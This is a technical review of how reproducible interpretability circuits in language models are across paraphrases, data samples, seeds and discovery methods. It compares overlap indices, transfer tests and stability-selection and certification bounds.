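If these overlap scores are read as comparisons between different questions, they give a floor for the overlap this method should find between equivalent inputs, as the overlap between circuits for related tasks does. Two phrasings of the question about Dallas should share more features than a question about Dallas and one about Oakland. The fall in overlap across layers fits this reading. It drops from 0.54 in the early layers to 0.29 in the late ones for the states, and from 0.50 to 0.16 for products. Early features that represent words such as "capital" can serve every question in a domain, while features close to the output have to promote a particular answer.

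Birardi and Paulo count the shared and unshared features in the Dallas and Oakland graphs, so the Jaccard index J can be calculated exactly. The graphs share 148 features, while 55 appear only in one and 62 only in the other, which gives a J of 0.56. Correcting for chance barely changes J because the dictionary is large. Pearson's correlation between the two selections is 0.72. The unshared features make up more than a quarter of each graph but carry only about a fifth of its influence on the answer. This pair is unusually similar, at about the 93rd percentile among pairs of states.

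In one reported result on phrasing, a feature's activity pattern was similar across the five prompts, and its strongest response fell on the same token 85–98% of the time. A feature therefore tends to keep its role when the wording changes, but this result doesn't measure how often the feature is included in the graph.

### Features that recur across a hundred prompts

In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trace graphs towards a concept instead of an output token. They first train a linear probe, a simple classifier that finds a direction $\theta$ in the network's activity that separates, say, toxic from harmless texts. The probe's score for a prompt is $\theta^\top x$, where $x$ is the residual stream at one layer, and the graph shows which features raised that score. They do this in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B for toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness.

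Across 100 prompts per concept, the features that best predicted the probe's score appeared in the graphs 6 to 21 times as often as a random feature. Palit and colleagues conclude that the graphs differ at the periphery but share a stable core. The ratio is hard to interpret without the random feature's rate, because 21 times a very small rate could still be small. Selecting the best predictors also favours common features. A feature that appears in only one of the 100 graphs can hardly predict the scores of the other 99, so the best predictors will recur more often than average even if the graphs have no stable core.

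The frequencies of individual features are easier to use. One toxicity feature appears in about half of the prompts, one reasoning feature in 71% and one sentiment feature in 87%. If appearances are independent between prompts, two randomly chosen graphs would share these features about 25%, 50% and 76% of the time, respectively. The sentiment feature is the most frequent but also the least specific, since it responds almost equally to positive and negative reviews. Palit and colleagues think it detects the kind of text rather than the sentiment.

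These results can't be converted to Φ, which requires the frequencies of all features and the average graph size. Palit and colleagues calculate a Jaccard index of up to about 0.9, but it compares neighbouring layers for the same prompt. The hundred prompts are also separate texts about the same concept, so they vary much more than paraphrases.

### Photographs in place of prompts

Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, looked for a circuit for each class of object, such as zebras, in vision transformers. These models cut an image into patches and process them much as language models process tokens. To make the corrupted version of a photograph, the researchers removed the animal and filled the gap with plausible background. Their method works like ACDC but judges each removal from the circuit by the model's score for the correct class.

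An image has no wording to change, so the closest equivalent input is another set of photographs of the same class. Żukowska and colleagues examine how robust their circuits are across experimental runs, but an overlap between two of these circuits means less than the same overlap between circuits in a language model.

Their circuits are chosen from far fewer possible edges than those of language models. To save time, they merge all the inputs to a layer's attention heads into one. A network of 12 layers with 12 heads each then has 2,041 edges, compared with 32,491 for GPT-2 small under the same counting method. Two random circuits of 200 edges would have an expected J of 0.05 in the smaller graph and 0.003 in the larger. Merging should also make circuits agree more, because connections from the same source to different heads in a layer count as the same edge.

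### The results on one scale

Three further sources report overlaps for edges. *CircuitSteer* (2026) resampled the example texts twice in Gemma-2-2B and found a J of 0.77 for toxicity and 0.58 for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The method turns each circuit into a steering vector, a direction added to the network's activity to change its behaviour. The two samples gave nearly parallel vectors, with cosine similarities of 0.90 for toxicity and 0.97 for sycophancy, so sycophancy had the more stable vector despite its less stable circuit. *CircuitSteer* attributes this to averaging over many features, which hides changes in individual edges.

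*Circuit Condensation* (2026) compares circuits across three random seeds of a procedure that retrains a model to concentrate a behaviour in fewer edges, so the model's weights may differ as well as the data. Median J ranged from 0.53 for indirect objects to 0.83 for copying repeated sequences. The low value is mostly due to a difference in circuit size. In a typical pair for indirect objects, 93% of the smaller circuit lies inside the larger one, which implies that the larger has about 1.7 times as many edges and that J could not have exceeded 0.6. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that the top 5% of edges had mean overlaps of 0.30 to 0.66 between prompt variants of one task.

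The next table converts the edge overlaps to chance-corrected values. For Méloux and colleagues, circuits of 1 to 26 edges are so small a part of the graph that the correction is negligible. Llama-3.2-1B has about 387,000 edges by the same count as GPT-2 small. The judge circuits have no single universe. Gemma-3-12B has about 1.46 million candidate edges for the grammar task, but Feldhus and colleagues draw their random sets from the edges that the method scored, and report a chance J of 0.007 to 0.05. Solving the formula for random circuits for $k/d$ gives

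$$\frac kd=\frac{2J_{\text{random}}}{1+J_{\text{random}}},$$

or 0.014 to 0.095, which is all that the Kuncheva index needs besides J.

| What changed | Source | J | Chance-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap sample | Méloux and colleagues | 0.43 | 0.59 |
| Fresh data | Méloux and colleagues | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Paraphrased prompts | Méloux and colleagues | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Half of the data | Feldhus and colleagues | 0.65 | 0.75–0.77 |
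| Reworded instruction | Feldhus and colleagues | 0.62 | 0.74–0.76 |
| Renamed labels as well | Feldhus and colleagues | 0.42 | 0.55–0.58 |
| Prompt variant | *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* | 0.30–0.66 | 0.43–0.78 |
| Random seed | *Circuit Condensation* | 0.53–0.83 | 0.71–0.91 |
| Resampled examples | *CircuitSteer* | 0.58–0.77 | 0.73–0.87 before correction |

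The conversions assume circuits of equal size, except for *Circuit Condensation*, which reports containment and so allows the use of Pearson's correlation. The figures are approximate where sizes vary between runs, as they may for Méloux and colleagues. Their rows use the five task-model combinations that have all three values.

Most of the corrected values lie between 0.55 and 0.9, so two circuits for the same task usually share more than half of their edges. Chance overlap between random edges explains almost none of this. Part of it could still arise because the method favors certain edges, and only the judge-circuit study provides a baseline overlap from other tasks.

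### What varies most

Reported stability depends most on the unit of analysis. For example, Li and Subramani's reuse figure for attention heads and MLP blocks differs from their figure for single neurons, although the two figures measure different things.

When the unit, method and number of examples are fixed, stability varies most between models and tasks. Split-half overlap for reviews was 22% in Gemma-3-12B and 78% in Qwen2.5-14B, and within Gemma-3-12B it ranged from 22% to 77% across tasks. A stability figure for one model is therefore weak evidence about another. Indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, the field's usual test case, is among the most stable combinations in the published results, so it is a poor guide to other models and tasks.

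Sample size comes next. Increasing the number of pairs from 145 to 500 added 24 points for reviews. This effect probably overlaps with the differences between models, since a model whose scores vary more from prompt to prompt needs more prompts to reach the same stability. Some of Gemma's apparent instability might disappear with a few thousand pairs.

Some changes in wording affect circuits much more than others. Paraphrasing whole prompts made little difference in the study by Méloux and colleagues, and Bayat Makou and colleagues found only slightly lower overlap between tokens of different frequency than between samples of the same frequency. Rephrasing an instruction lowered overlap by three points on average compared with splitting the data. Renaming the labels lowered it by a further 15 to 21 points, nearly as much as the larger sample had raised it.

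Even on identical prompts, changing the discovery method can alter a circuit far more than any rewording did in these studies. When Feldhus and colleagues replaced the ordinary gradient with one computed under different rules, the top 200 edges overlapped by 42% on average. In a smaller test on ten pairs of prompts, ACDC's circuits overlapped with those of their main method by only 2–3%, though some divergence between such different methods is natural.

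## When the components differ, has the mechanism changed?

Suppose a method finds one circuit on a set of prompts and another on their paraphrases, and the two share only half of their edges. Noise in the scores may have moved some edges across the cutoff for inclusion. The model may contain several sets of edges that do the same job, any of which the method could return. Or the model may compute the answer differently for the two wordings. An overlap index can take the same value in all three cases, so telling them apart requires testing what the circuits do.

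### Transfer tests

A transfer test takes the circuit found on one set of inputs and evaluates it on another. Some inputs are harder for any circuit, so the fair comparison is with the native circuit, the one found on the second set. If $f(C_i, D_j)$ is the faithfulness of the circuit from inputs $i$ on test prompts from $j$, the shortfall is

$$\Delta_{i\to j} = f(C_j, D_j) - f(C_i, D_j).$$

| Why the circuits differ | Shortfall | Overlap as the number of prompts grows |
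|---|---|---|
| Noise in selection | Small in both directions | Rises |
| Interchangeable circuits | Small in both directions | Can stay low |
| Different computations | Large in at least one direction | Can stay low |

A large shortfall is therefore evidence of different computations. A small one is compatible with noise, interchangeable circuits, or a circuit that contains two mechanisms. Rai, Geva and Yao demonstrate the last possibility in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a circuit for addition had a faithfulness of −0.17 on a task about which object is in which box, and the box circuit scored 0.12 on addition. A circuit found on an equal mixture of the two tasks scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box task. Nearly all its edges came from one or both of the separate circuits.

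### Seventy-five circuits for one copying task

Bayat Makou and colleagues used a copying task in which each prompt contains five unrelated words, a target word, ten distracting words and the first five again, after which the model should produce the target. They matched word lengths across the four frequency bands and added a control condition that samples from all four in proportion to frequency. For each of these five conditions, they ran ACDC on three independent draws of words in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which produced 75 circuits. They set the threshold once per model, on the control condition, to avoid tuning it to any one band.

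| Model | J, same band | J, different bands | Accuracy on own band | Accuracy on other bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 42% | 39% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 92% | 90% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96% | 95% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 93% | 90% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 88% | 86% |

Word frequency affects which edges ACDC selects, since the gap between the two J columns is statistically reliable in every model. But the gap is at most 0.032, and circuits from two draws of the same band already differ in many edges. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from different bands share only about 54% of their edges, yet moving a circuit to another band lowers its accuracy by two points. Similarly, the two breast-cancer signatures shared one gene but gave the same result for most patients.

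The averages hide an asymmetry between rare and common words. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the two rarer bands reached 92.1% on the two more common ones, while circuits from the more common bands reached only 71.7% on the rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to size, because the rare-word circuits were larger and contained most of the edges in the others. Their replication on subject–verb agreement supports that explanation, since the rare-word circuits there were not consistently larger and the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models.

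### Do band-specific edges do band-specific work?

To test for specialisation more directly, Bayat Makou and colleagues added the edges specific to one band to a universal core, the edges present in all five conditions. If the added edges helped only with their own band, accuracy should have risen mainly on that band. In Pythia-1.4B, it rose by 76 percentage points on that band and by 73 on the others, compared with one point when the same number of random edges was added. Across the five models, the gain on other bands was 81–97% of the gain on the edges' own band.

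The reported gains seem inconsistent with the definition of the added edges, which complicates this result. Bayat Makou and colleagues define these edges as those found in only one condition. In every model, adding them closes the whole gap between the universal core and the complete circuit in the condition they came from. But the paper also reports that such edges contribute almost nothing once the edges shared by at least three conditions are in place. Those shared edges alone close at least 99% of the gap in the models above 70M. The numbers would make most sense if the test had added every edge in a circuit outside the universal core, including edges that several other conditions also use. The transfer would then be partly a result of how the test was built. The comparison of complete circuits in the table is safer evidence because it does not depend on how anyone sorts the edges.

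The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting an own-band advantage of 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model, so its negative result is informative. It found an advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 points, which was significant in all five models. The bands are therefore not perfectly interchangeable, but any specialisation at this level is small.

Bayat Makou and colleagues suspect that even this small remaining advantage is an artefact of replacing excluded edges with their values on a corrupted prompt. It disappeared when they used zeros instead. In the three largest models, however, zeros damaged the network so badly that the added edges gained at most 0.4 points on any band, too little to reveal an advantage. Pythia-160M gives a better test, because the added edges gained 12.7 points both on their own band and on others. Replacing the values with averages gave own-band advantages of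 5 to 7 points in the three largest models. These were larger than with the original method, but none was statistically significant, so the source of the small advantage is still unclear.

They also transplanted the residual stream at the last token from a prompt in one band into a prompt from another. In the models above 70M, the output followed the prompt that the residual stream came from at least 94% of the time, and it made almost no difference whether the two prompts came from the same band. But these results come from late layers, such as the 23rd of 24, where the answer is probably already in place. Two different mechanisms could produce the same result in this test if they store the answer in the same format.

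### A model with two known routes

A transfer test is informative only if it can fail, so Bayat Makou and colleagues checked theirs on models that compute the answer in two ways. They trained ten small transformers on prompts that open with one of two cue tokens. Under one cue, the model must find an earlier occurrence of a query token and copy the token after it. Under the other, it must ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table.

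Seven models learned both rules. In six of them, disabling the attention heads above the first layer damaged copying but not the memorised answers, while disabling the MLP blocks in the same layers did the reverse. The researchers ran the full procedure on these six.

| Measurement in the two-route models | Same rule | Different rules |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard index | 0.789 | 0.211 |
| Accuracy of a transferred circuit | 99.9% | 57.7% |

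Accuracy here means preferring the right answer to the other rule's answer, so guessing would score 50%. Edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The procedure can therefore detect different computations when they use largely separate parts of a small network. Whether it would detect a pretrained model using the same heads in two different ways is less clear. ACDC also does not distinguish token positions, so if two bands used an edge at different tokens, a transferred circuit would keep the edge at both.

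### Why keeping a unit's other edges hides the pattern

Many studies test a circuit by keeping all the outgoing edges of its units. A circuit with a few thousand edges involves a large share of a model's heads and MLP blocks, so this rule restores much of the network that the discovery method had removed. If one circuit contains an edge from head 5.5 to head 8.6 and another contains an edge from head 5.5 to head 9.9, both tests keep both edges, so they can't measure the effect of that difference between the circuits.

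Under the permissive rule, the universal core in Pythia-1.4B rose 85 points in apparent accuracy, from only 12% with its own edges to about 97% with the extra ones. Even an incomplete circuit can therefore pass a transfer test under this rule. The test needs to keep exactly the edges on which the circuits are supposed to differ.

### Circuits that fail to transfer

Rai, Geva and Yao found much larger shortfalls. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks. For each variant, they used EAP-IG on 600 prompts to find a circuit, keeping the top 5% of edges, and then tested the circuit on 200 prompts from another variant. They counted a shortfall as a failure only if it exceeded the variation from resampling the test prompts. Of 136 pairs of variants, 43 had circuits that transferred in both directions, 86 in only one direction, and 7 in neither.

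The table gives three of those seven pairs. In the box task, the prompt lists eight objects in lettered boxes and asks what one box contains. The variants differ in where that box appears in the list.

| Model | Found on | Tested on | Transferred circuit | Native circuit | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Third box | Eighth box | 39% | 93% | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Eighth box | Third box | 96% | 108% | 0.46 |
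| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | First box | Eighth box | 52% | 91% | 0.45 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Eighth box | First box | 79% | 97% | 0.45 |
| GPT-2 small | Names | Letters | 56% | 83% | 0.30 |
| GPT-2 small | Letters | Names | 60% | 73% | 0.30 |

A drop from 93% to 39% is far too large for a few edges near the cutoff to explain, even though the two circuits share 63% of their edges. The reverse transfer is less convincing evidence of a different mechanism. The transferred circuit's 96% counts as a failure because the native circuit scored 108%, but 96% is closer to the full model's behaviour. In Qwen2.5, the circuit for the last box reached at least 86% on all eight positions. Most likely, the other circuits lack something the model needs for the last box, and the last box's circuit includes most of what they contain.

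The Llama pair is better evidence for two partly different computations, because neither circuit comes close to the native one. In the GPT-2 pair, the possible answers change from first names to letters, as in "Person X", so the pair doesn't meet the conditions for equivalent inputs.

Native circuits also vary in quality, and the threshold for failure ignores this. On prompts about the fifth box, Qwen2.5's native circuit scored 75%, and six of the seven circuits from other positions did better. Chance can hide a transfer failure by producing a poor native circuit, or create one by producing a poor transferred circuit. Exchanging circuits between two samples of the same variant would show how large this chance variation is. Bayat Makou and colleagues did this for the copying task, and accuracy changed by less than 2%.

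Overlap predicted transfer poorly. The median J was 0.45 for pairs that failed to transfer in either direction, 0.55 for pairs that failed in one direction, and 0.54 for pairs that transferred in both. Llama's circuits for adding two numbers and for adding three had a J of only 0.36, yet their scores were identical on each kind of sum.

The reliability of a transfer test also depends on its score. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of equal-sized circuits produced by four discovery methods. In 13.2–24.4% of pairs, depending on the method, the circuit with the better faithfulness score agreed less often with the full model's answers on new prompts. They trace part of the problem to the replaced signals outside the circuit, which change the inputs of the components inside it. When they restored selected original signals in 100 such cases, the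 ranking was correct in 96. In separate circuits that they built by hand, with corrupted values as replacements, the wrongly preferred circuit was worse by an average of one to four percentage points in the language-model tasks. A difference of this size is enough to cast doubt on a shortfall of six points, but probably not on one of 54.

### The same head with a different input

Components can also stay the same while the computation changes. Franco and colleagues traced the signals that make each attention head attend to a particular token. A signal is what one earlier component writes along one direction the head responds to. In GPT-2 small, the circuits for the two name orders both use head 9.9, which copies the name to the output, but the head receives markedly different signals in each.

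When the right name comes second, as in "Jack and Kelly … Jack", four heads add a signal to "Kelly" that was automatically labelled "second item in a parallel pair", and head 9.9 uses that signal to find the name. When the right name comes first, this signal would pick out the wrong person, and head 9.9 relies on more general signs of parallel structure. The labels are tentative because a language model wrote them and only 63% of GPT-2's signals passed a test of whether their label was meaningful. The signals used in the two cases differ regardless of how they are labelled.

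Translation has a similar effect. In mGPT, a multilingual model, the circuits for English, Spanish, French and Portuguese prompts share components, but some of their signals differ, so the circuits group first by name order and then by language. A list of heads or ordinary edges would not show these differences, because the same edge can carry different signals on different prompts.

Franco and colleagues did not test whether circuits transfer between the two name orders, but Rai, Geva and Yao's results include that comparison for GPT-2 small. The circuit for "John and Mary … John" scored 0.55 on the opposite order, close to the 0.59 scored by that order's own circuit. The circuit for "Mary and John … John" scored only 0.52 on the opposite order, where that order's own circuit scored 0.85. Transfer failed in only one direction, as one might expect if the first circuit contained an additional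 route. But the second circuit was also weak on its own prompts, scoring 0.59, so poor discovery could explain the result equally well.

### Stability as a property of the model

Most of this literature treats unstable circuits as a problem with the measurement. In *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, Sun (2025) treats them as information about the model. The idea is that a model which has learned a general method should apply it to every part of a task. Sun divides the task into subtasks, scores every edge on each, and calls the model ε-stable if

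$$\inf_{S\in\mathscr P}\;\mathbb E_{s,s'\sim S}\big[K(c_s,c_{s'})\big]>\varepsilon.$$

Here $c_s$ is the list of edge scores on subtask $s$, $K$ is Spearman's rho, and $\mathscr P$ is a collection of ways to divide the task. The infimum picks out the division on which the scores agree least.

The order of two numbers doesn't affect their sum, but Gemma-2-2B's edge scores separated addition problems with a longer first number from those with a longer second number. Its accuracy also changed with the order, in some cases by more than 20 percentage points. The model seems not to have learned that the order is irrelevant.

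Sun's experiment with phi-1.5, a small model from Microsoft, shows why stability isn't always desirable. Adding parentheses to an expression that contains only "not", "True" and "False" cannot change its value, yet the edge scores changed and accuracy fell by 40%. In expressions that also contain "and", parentheses can change the value, so a competent model should process them differently. The edge scores changed there too, but accuracy held up. Deciding whether such instability is a fault therefore requires knowing whether the parentheses can affect the answer.

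These associations come from a few case studies that didn't include transfer tests. Asking a model to reason step by step also raised stability and accuracy on sports questions, but the subtasks in that experiment were made by randomly splitting one data set into fifths. Sun acknowledges that it therefore measures something closer to sampling variation.

A deeper disagreement is over whether interchangeable circuits count as instability. Sun counts them, arguing that a model with duplicate mechanisms takes longer to describe, which weakens the guarantees that learning theory can give about new inputs. The copying results fit poorly with a simple version of that argument. From Pythia-70M to Pythia-1.4B, J between circuits from the same band fell from 0.80 to 0.39, while task accuracy rose from 30–67% to more than 92%. Larger models can evidently copy better while their discovered circuits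 agree less, though Sun's measure uses scores for all edges and might behave differently.

### Noise and non-identifiability

Statisticians call something non-identifiable when even unlimited data could not determine it. A task's circuit is non-identifiable if several circuits satisfy every criterion equally well. In 2025, Méloux and colleagues demonstrated this in networks small enough to search completely. According to a summary by Bayat Makou and colleagues, Méloux's team trained the networks on Boolean functions, such as "A and not B", and listed all the valid explanations. They found several error-free circuits for one network and several interpretations of one circuit, and the number of valid explanations grew dramatically with the size of the network.

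Sampling noise is a different problem because more prompts reduce it. The two problems are easy to confuse when a model has interchangeable parts. Suppose either of two edges can complete a circuit, their true scores are 0.100 and 0.099, and each score varies across prompts by about as much as its mean.

| Prompts per run | Chance that two runs choose different edges |
|---|---|
| 100 | 50% |
| 100,000 | 2% |

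With enough prompts, the method almost always returns the first edge, so the circuit is now stable. But the other edge would still work equally well. More data has removed the noise but not the non-identifiability, so even a perfectly stable circuit need not be the only one that works.

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues looked for alternative circuits. They optimized a selection of GPT-2's edges to perform indirect object identification with all other edges set to zero, then optimized a second selection with a penalty for reusing edges from the first. The two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, both rank the correct name above the other every time. They share only 96 edges, for a J of 0.04, about twice the chance value.

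Two nearly separate sets of edges can thus do the task in isolation, but this does not show that GPT-2 uses both. When Chen and colleagues removed the first circuit and kept everything else, accuracy fell to 46%, about what guessing between two names would give, even though 93% of the second circuit remained. Apparently, the second circuit does not work when the rest of the network is running.

Removing any one of the 75 copying circuits from the full model reduced accuracy to below half a percent. If the model had an independent second route, it should have kept copying, so the circuits are not complete spares for one another either. Only part of each circuit seems interchangeable, and that part is attached to edges the model needs. To show that a model has two full routes, an analyst would have to find that the behaviour survives the removal of either one alone but not of both.

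Interchangeability also has to be shown for each source of variation. Mahale's circuits, which came from varying the analysis settings, were functionally uncorrelated.

### Giving credit for similar components

If two runs choose different but interchangeable edges, an analyst may want an index that counts this as agreement. Research on feature selection offers two approaches. Sechidis and colleagues generalise Φ with a matrix $C$ whose entries say how similar each pair of features is, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for equivalent:

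$$\Phi_C = 1-\frac{\operatorname{tr}(CS)}{\operatorname{tr}(C\Sigma^0)}.$$

Here $S$ contains the variances and covariances of the selections across runs, $\Sigma^0$ contains their expected values under random selection, and tr sums a matrix's diagonal entries. If no two features are similar, $C$ has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the formula reduces to Φ.

Bommert and Rahnenführer use a cutoff instead. Any two features above a chosen similarity count as exchangeable. One of their measures pairs up as many of the unshared features as possible, with each feature used once. If there are $m$ such pairs and both selections have $k$ features, the score is

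$$\frac{(r+m)-E[r+m]}{k-E[r+m]},$$

where the expected value comes from random selections of the same size. Including $m$ in it matters, because random selections also contain similar features.

Suppose two runs each select ten edges from a large network and share five. Each of the other five edges in one run has a counterpart in the other run with similarity $c$, and no other edges are similar. Then Φ is about 0.5, and Sechidis and colleagues' index is about $0.5+0.5c$.

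| Similarity of the counterparts | Graded index | Index with a cutoff of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 0.95 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The result depends a lot on what "similar" means. For genes, correlation is a natural choice, since two genes that rise and fall together give a classifier much the same information. For edges, correlation can be badly misleading. If a signal passes from head 5.5 to head 8.6 and on to head 9.9, the scores of those two edges may be almost perfectly correlated across prompts, but neither edge can replace the other, because the signal has to pass through both. Two edges on parallel routes may be able to replace each other even if their scores are uncorrelated, or negatively correlated because one compensates when the other is weak.

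Position in the network is an easier criterion to apply. An analyst could treat edges as similar if they connect the same two heads and differ only in whether they supply the query, key or value. But these edges often do different jobs, because the three inputs have different roles.

A definition that fits circuits better would use an intervention. Remove edge $e$ from circuit $C$, insert edge $g$ in its place, and measure how much of the lost faithfulness returns:

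$$s(e,g)=\frac{f(C\setminus e\cup g)-f(C\setminus e)}{f(C)-f(C\setminus e)}.$$

A value near 1 means that $g$ can replace $e$ in this circuit. The value may differ in another circuit or when $e$ replaces $g$, and it is undefined if removing $e$ has no effect. For a 200-edge circuit in GPT-2 small, testing every possible replacement would take about 6.5 million evaluations. Testing only the edges that differ between two circuits is feasible, since 50 unmatched edges in each circuit give 2,500 swaps.

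Single swaps can still miss substitutes that work only in groups. If one circuit uses a two-edge detour where the other has a direct edge, neither edge of the detour restores anything alone, so the index counts the detour and the direct edge as different even though the circuits do the same thing. A transfer test of the complete circuits would catch this case.

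## Can a stable core be extracted from circuits that vary?

If only some edges recur across runs, an analyst can treat those as the core of the circuit. This requires only selection frequencies and a threshold, but the result depends heavily on the threshold. In the 330 later-year circuits that Méloux and colleagues found, 94 edges appeared in at least 30% of the circuits, 44 in at least half, four in more than 80%, and one in more than 90%, but none appeared in all of them.

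### Stability selection

Statisticians have a version of this procedure with a guarantee. *Stability Selection* (Meinshausen and Bühlmann, 2008) applies a selection method to about 100 random halves of the data and keeps every variable selected in at least a fraction π of the runs.

Meinshausen and Bühlmann ran one of their tests on the activity of 4,088 genes in 115 samples of a bacterium that produces vitamin B2. They shuffled the readings of all but six genes across the samples, so they knew those genes were irrelevant. The lasso, with its penalty set by cross-validation, selected 14 shuffled genes. Only three of the six intact genes stood out in a plot of the lasso's coefficients, but at least four did in a plot of selection frequencies. When they also varied the lasso's penalties at random, all six ranked above every shuffled gene.

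Their main theorem limits the expected number of false selections, $V$:

$$E(V)\le\frac{q^2}{(2\pi-1)\,p}.$$

Here $p$ is the number of candidates and $q$ is the average number selected per run. For circuits, $p$ is the universe size $d$ and $q$ is the circuit size $k$.

The bound comes from repeatedly splitting the data into two disjoint halves. If the method selects an edge from one half with probability θ, it selects that edge from both halves with probability θ². An edge with a frequency of at least π across all the halves must be selected from both halves in at least a share 2π − 1 of the splits. For a frequency of 90%, that share is at least 80%. The share has mean θ², so by Markov's inequality it reaches 2π − 1 with probability at most θ²/(2π − 1). If θ is at most $q/p$ for every irrelevant edge, summing this probability over at most $p$ such edges gives the bound.

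For GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges, with 200 edges per run and a threshold of 0.9, the bound is 200²/(0.8 × 32,491), or about 1.5 false edges.

| Candidates | Selected per run | Threshold π | Most false selections expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,491 edges | 200 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| 32,491 edges | 200 | 0.6 | 6.2 |
| 32,491 edges | 2,000 | 0.9 | 154 |
| 144 heads | 20 | 0.9 | 3.5 |
| 144 heads | 72 | 0.9 | 45 |

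The bound grows with the square of the circuit size, so it says little about large circuits or circuits of heads.

### What counts as a false edge?

Meinshausen and Bühlmann define a false selection as a selected variable whose coefficient in the true model is zero. The closest equivalent in a circuit is an edge whose average effect over all possible prompts is exactly zero. But most edges that carry any signal from the corrupted token probably have some small effect, so a core could contain almost no false edges by this definition and still include many that hardly matter.

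The theorem also assumes that the method does no worse than random guessing and that the irrelevant variables are exchangeable, meaning the method treats them all alike. Exchangeability is doubtful for circuits. Suppose a method gives high scores to 50 edges between MLP blocks whatever the task, and selects them in 99% of the half-samples. All 50 would enter the core even though none is specific to the task, and the bound of 1.5 would not apply.

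*Variable selection with error control* (Shah and Samworth, 2011) removes both assumptions by counting variables that the method selects with probability at most θ, rather than irrelevant variables. The expected number of these in the core is at most θ/(2π − 1) times the expected number in a single run. The result holds for any selection method, even with a single pair of halves.

This version does apply to circuits if the prompts are drawn independently from one source. With θ equal to $q/p$, or 0.6%, the core in the example contains on average at most 1.5 edges that the method would select from no more than 0.6% of half-samples. If the share of splits in which the method selects an edge from both halves also has a single-peaked distribution, Shah and Samworth's sharper bound lowers this to about 0.5 for 50 pairs of halves.

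This is a modest guarantee of repeatability. An analyst would also want to exclude edges that the method selects less than half the time, but the first bound only limits the number of these in the core to 0.5/0.8, or 63%, of the number in an ordinary run. If 60 of the 200 edges in a run are selected this rarely, the bound allows up to 37 of them in the core.

### Certified Circuits

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, ask how much the prompt set can change without changing the core. They delete each prompt independently with probability $p_{\text{del}}$, run a discovery method on the remaining prompts, and repeat this 1,000 times. A component enters the circuit if the share of runs that select it exceeds τ. If the share that leave it out exceeds τ, the procedure certifies it as outside the circuit. Otherwise the procedure abstains, and the component stays out without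 a certificate. A statistical test accounts for the limited number of runs.

The guarantee uses the chance that random deletion removes every prompt that someone has edited. Suppose they replace $r$ prompts. With probability $p_{\text{del}}^{\,r}$, a run deletes all the replacements, and only original prompts remain. The edit can therefore lower a component's share of the votes by at most $1-p_{\text{del}}^{\,r}$. A component that started above τ keeps its majority as long as $\tau-(1-p_{\text{del}}^{\,r})\ge\tfrac12$, which gives the certified radius

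$$r=\left\lfloor\frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p_{\text{del}}}\right\rfloor.$$

With τ = 0.95 and $p_{\text{del}}$ = 0.6, the fraction is 1.17, so the certificate covers one inserted, deleted or replaced input.

Anani and colleagues claim the theorem shows that a certified component stays certified after the edit, but their proof only shows that it keeps a majority. With the settings above, replacing one input could lower a component's vote from 96% to 56%. Running the procedure again would then leave the component out, because 56% is below the 95% threshold.

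The GPT-2 small experiments apply EAP-IG to 100 prompts per task, with deletion probabilities of 0.95 or 0.99 and radii from 8 to 59. At 0.99, a run keeps one prompt on average, and 37% of runs keep none. Since only 63% of runs keep any prompts, an edge could win 85% of the votes only if the software also selected it in runs with no prompts. If the software redraws empty sets instead, the deletions no longer follow the distribution that the formula assumes. The radii of 42, 50 and 59 are therefore doubtful. The radii of 8 and 9 are more reliable, because runs at 0.95 keep about five prompts on average and fewer than 1% are empty.

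Rewording every prompt counts as 100 edits, which is beyond all these radii. No choice of settings fixes this, because covering a change to all $N$ prompts requires $p_{\text{del}}^{\,N}$ to be at least 1.5 − τ, which is always more than one half. Since $p_{\text{del}}^{\,N}$ is also the probability that a run keeps no prompts, more than half of the runs would be empty.

The certificate covers any edit within its radius, including edits that change the task. A valid radius of 59 would mean that an edge kept its majority even after someone replaced 59 of the 100 prompts with prompts for another task. Only edges that the method selects for many tasks are likely to keep their majority after such a change, so requiring a large radius may favour generic edges.

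### Certified circuits in GPT-2 and image models

Anani and colleagues compare the circuits by accuracy and size. The table lists each circuit at the size where its accuracy peaks. Some test prompts are of the same kind as those used to discover the circuits, and others contain added distractions, such as an extra clause about the object.

| Task and test prompts | Accuracy, EAP-IG | Accuracy, certified | Edges kept, EAP-IG | Edges kept, certified |
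|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, same kind | 100% | 100% | 30.0% | 12.9% |
| Indirect object, distractions | 99% | 100% | 80.0% | 48.7% |
| Harder indirect object, same kind | 100% | 100% | 20.0% | 12.5% |
| Harder indirect object, distractions | 85% | 91% | 30.0% | 29.7% |
| Later year, same kind | 100% | 100% | 4.0% | 1.0% |
| Later year, distractions | 100% | 100% | 4.0% | 0.8% |

The certified circuits do at least as well with fewer edges, although 48.7% of GPT-2 small's edges is still nearly 16,000. The comparison somewhat favours certification because Anani and colleagues tried nine combinations of τ and $p_{\text{del}}$ and report the most accurate one for each row, choosing the smaller circuit in a tie.

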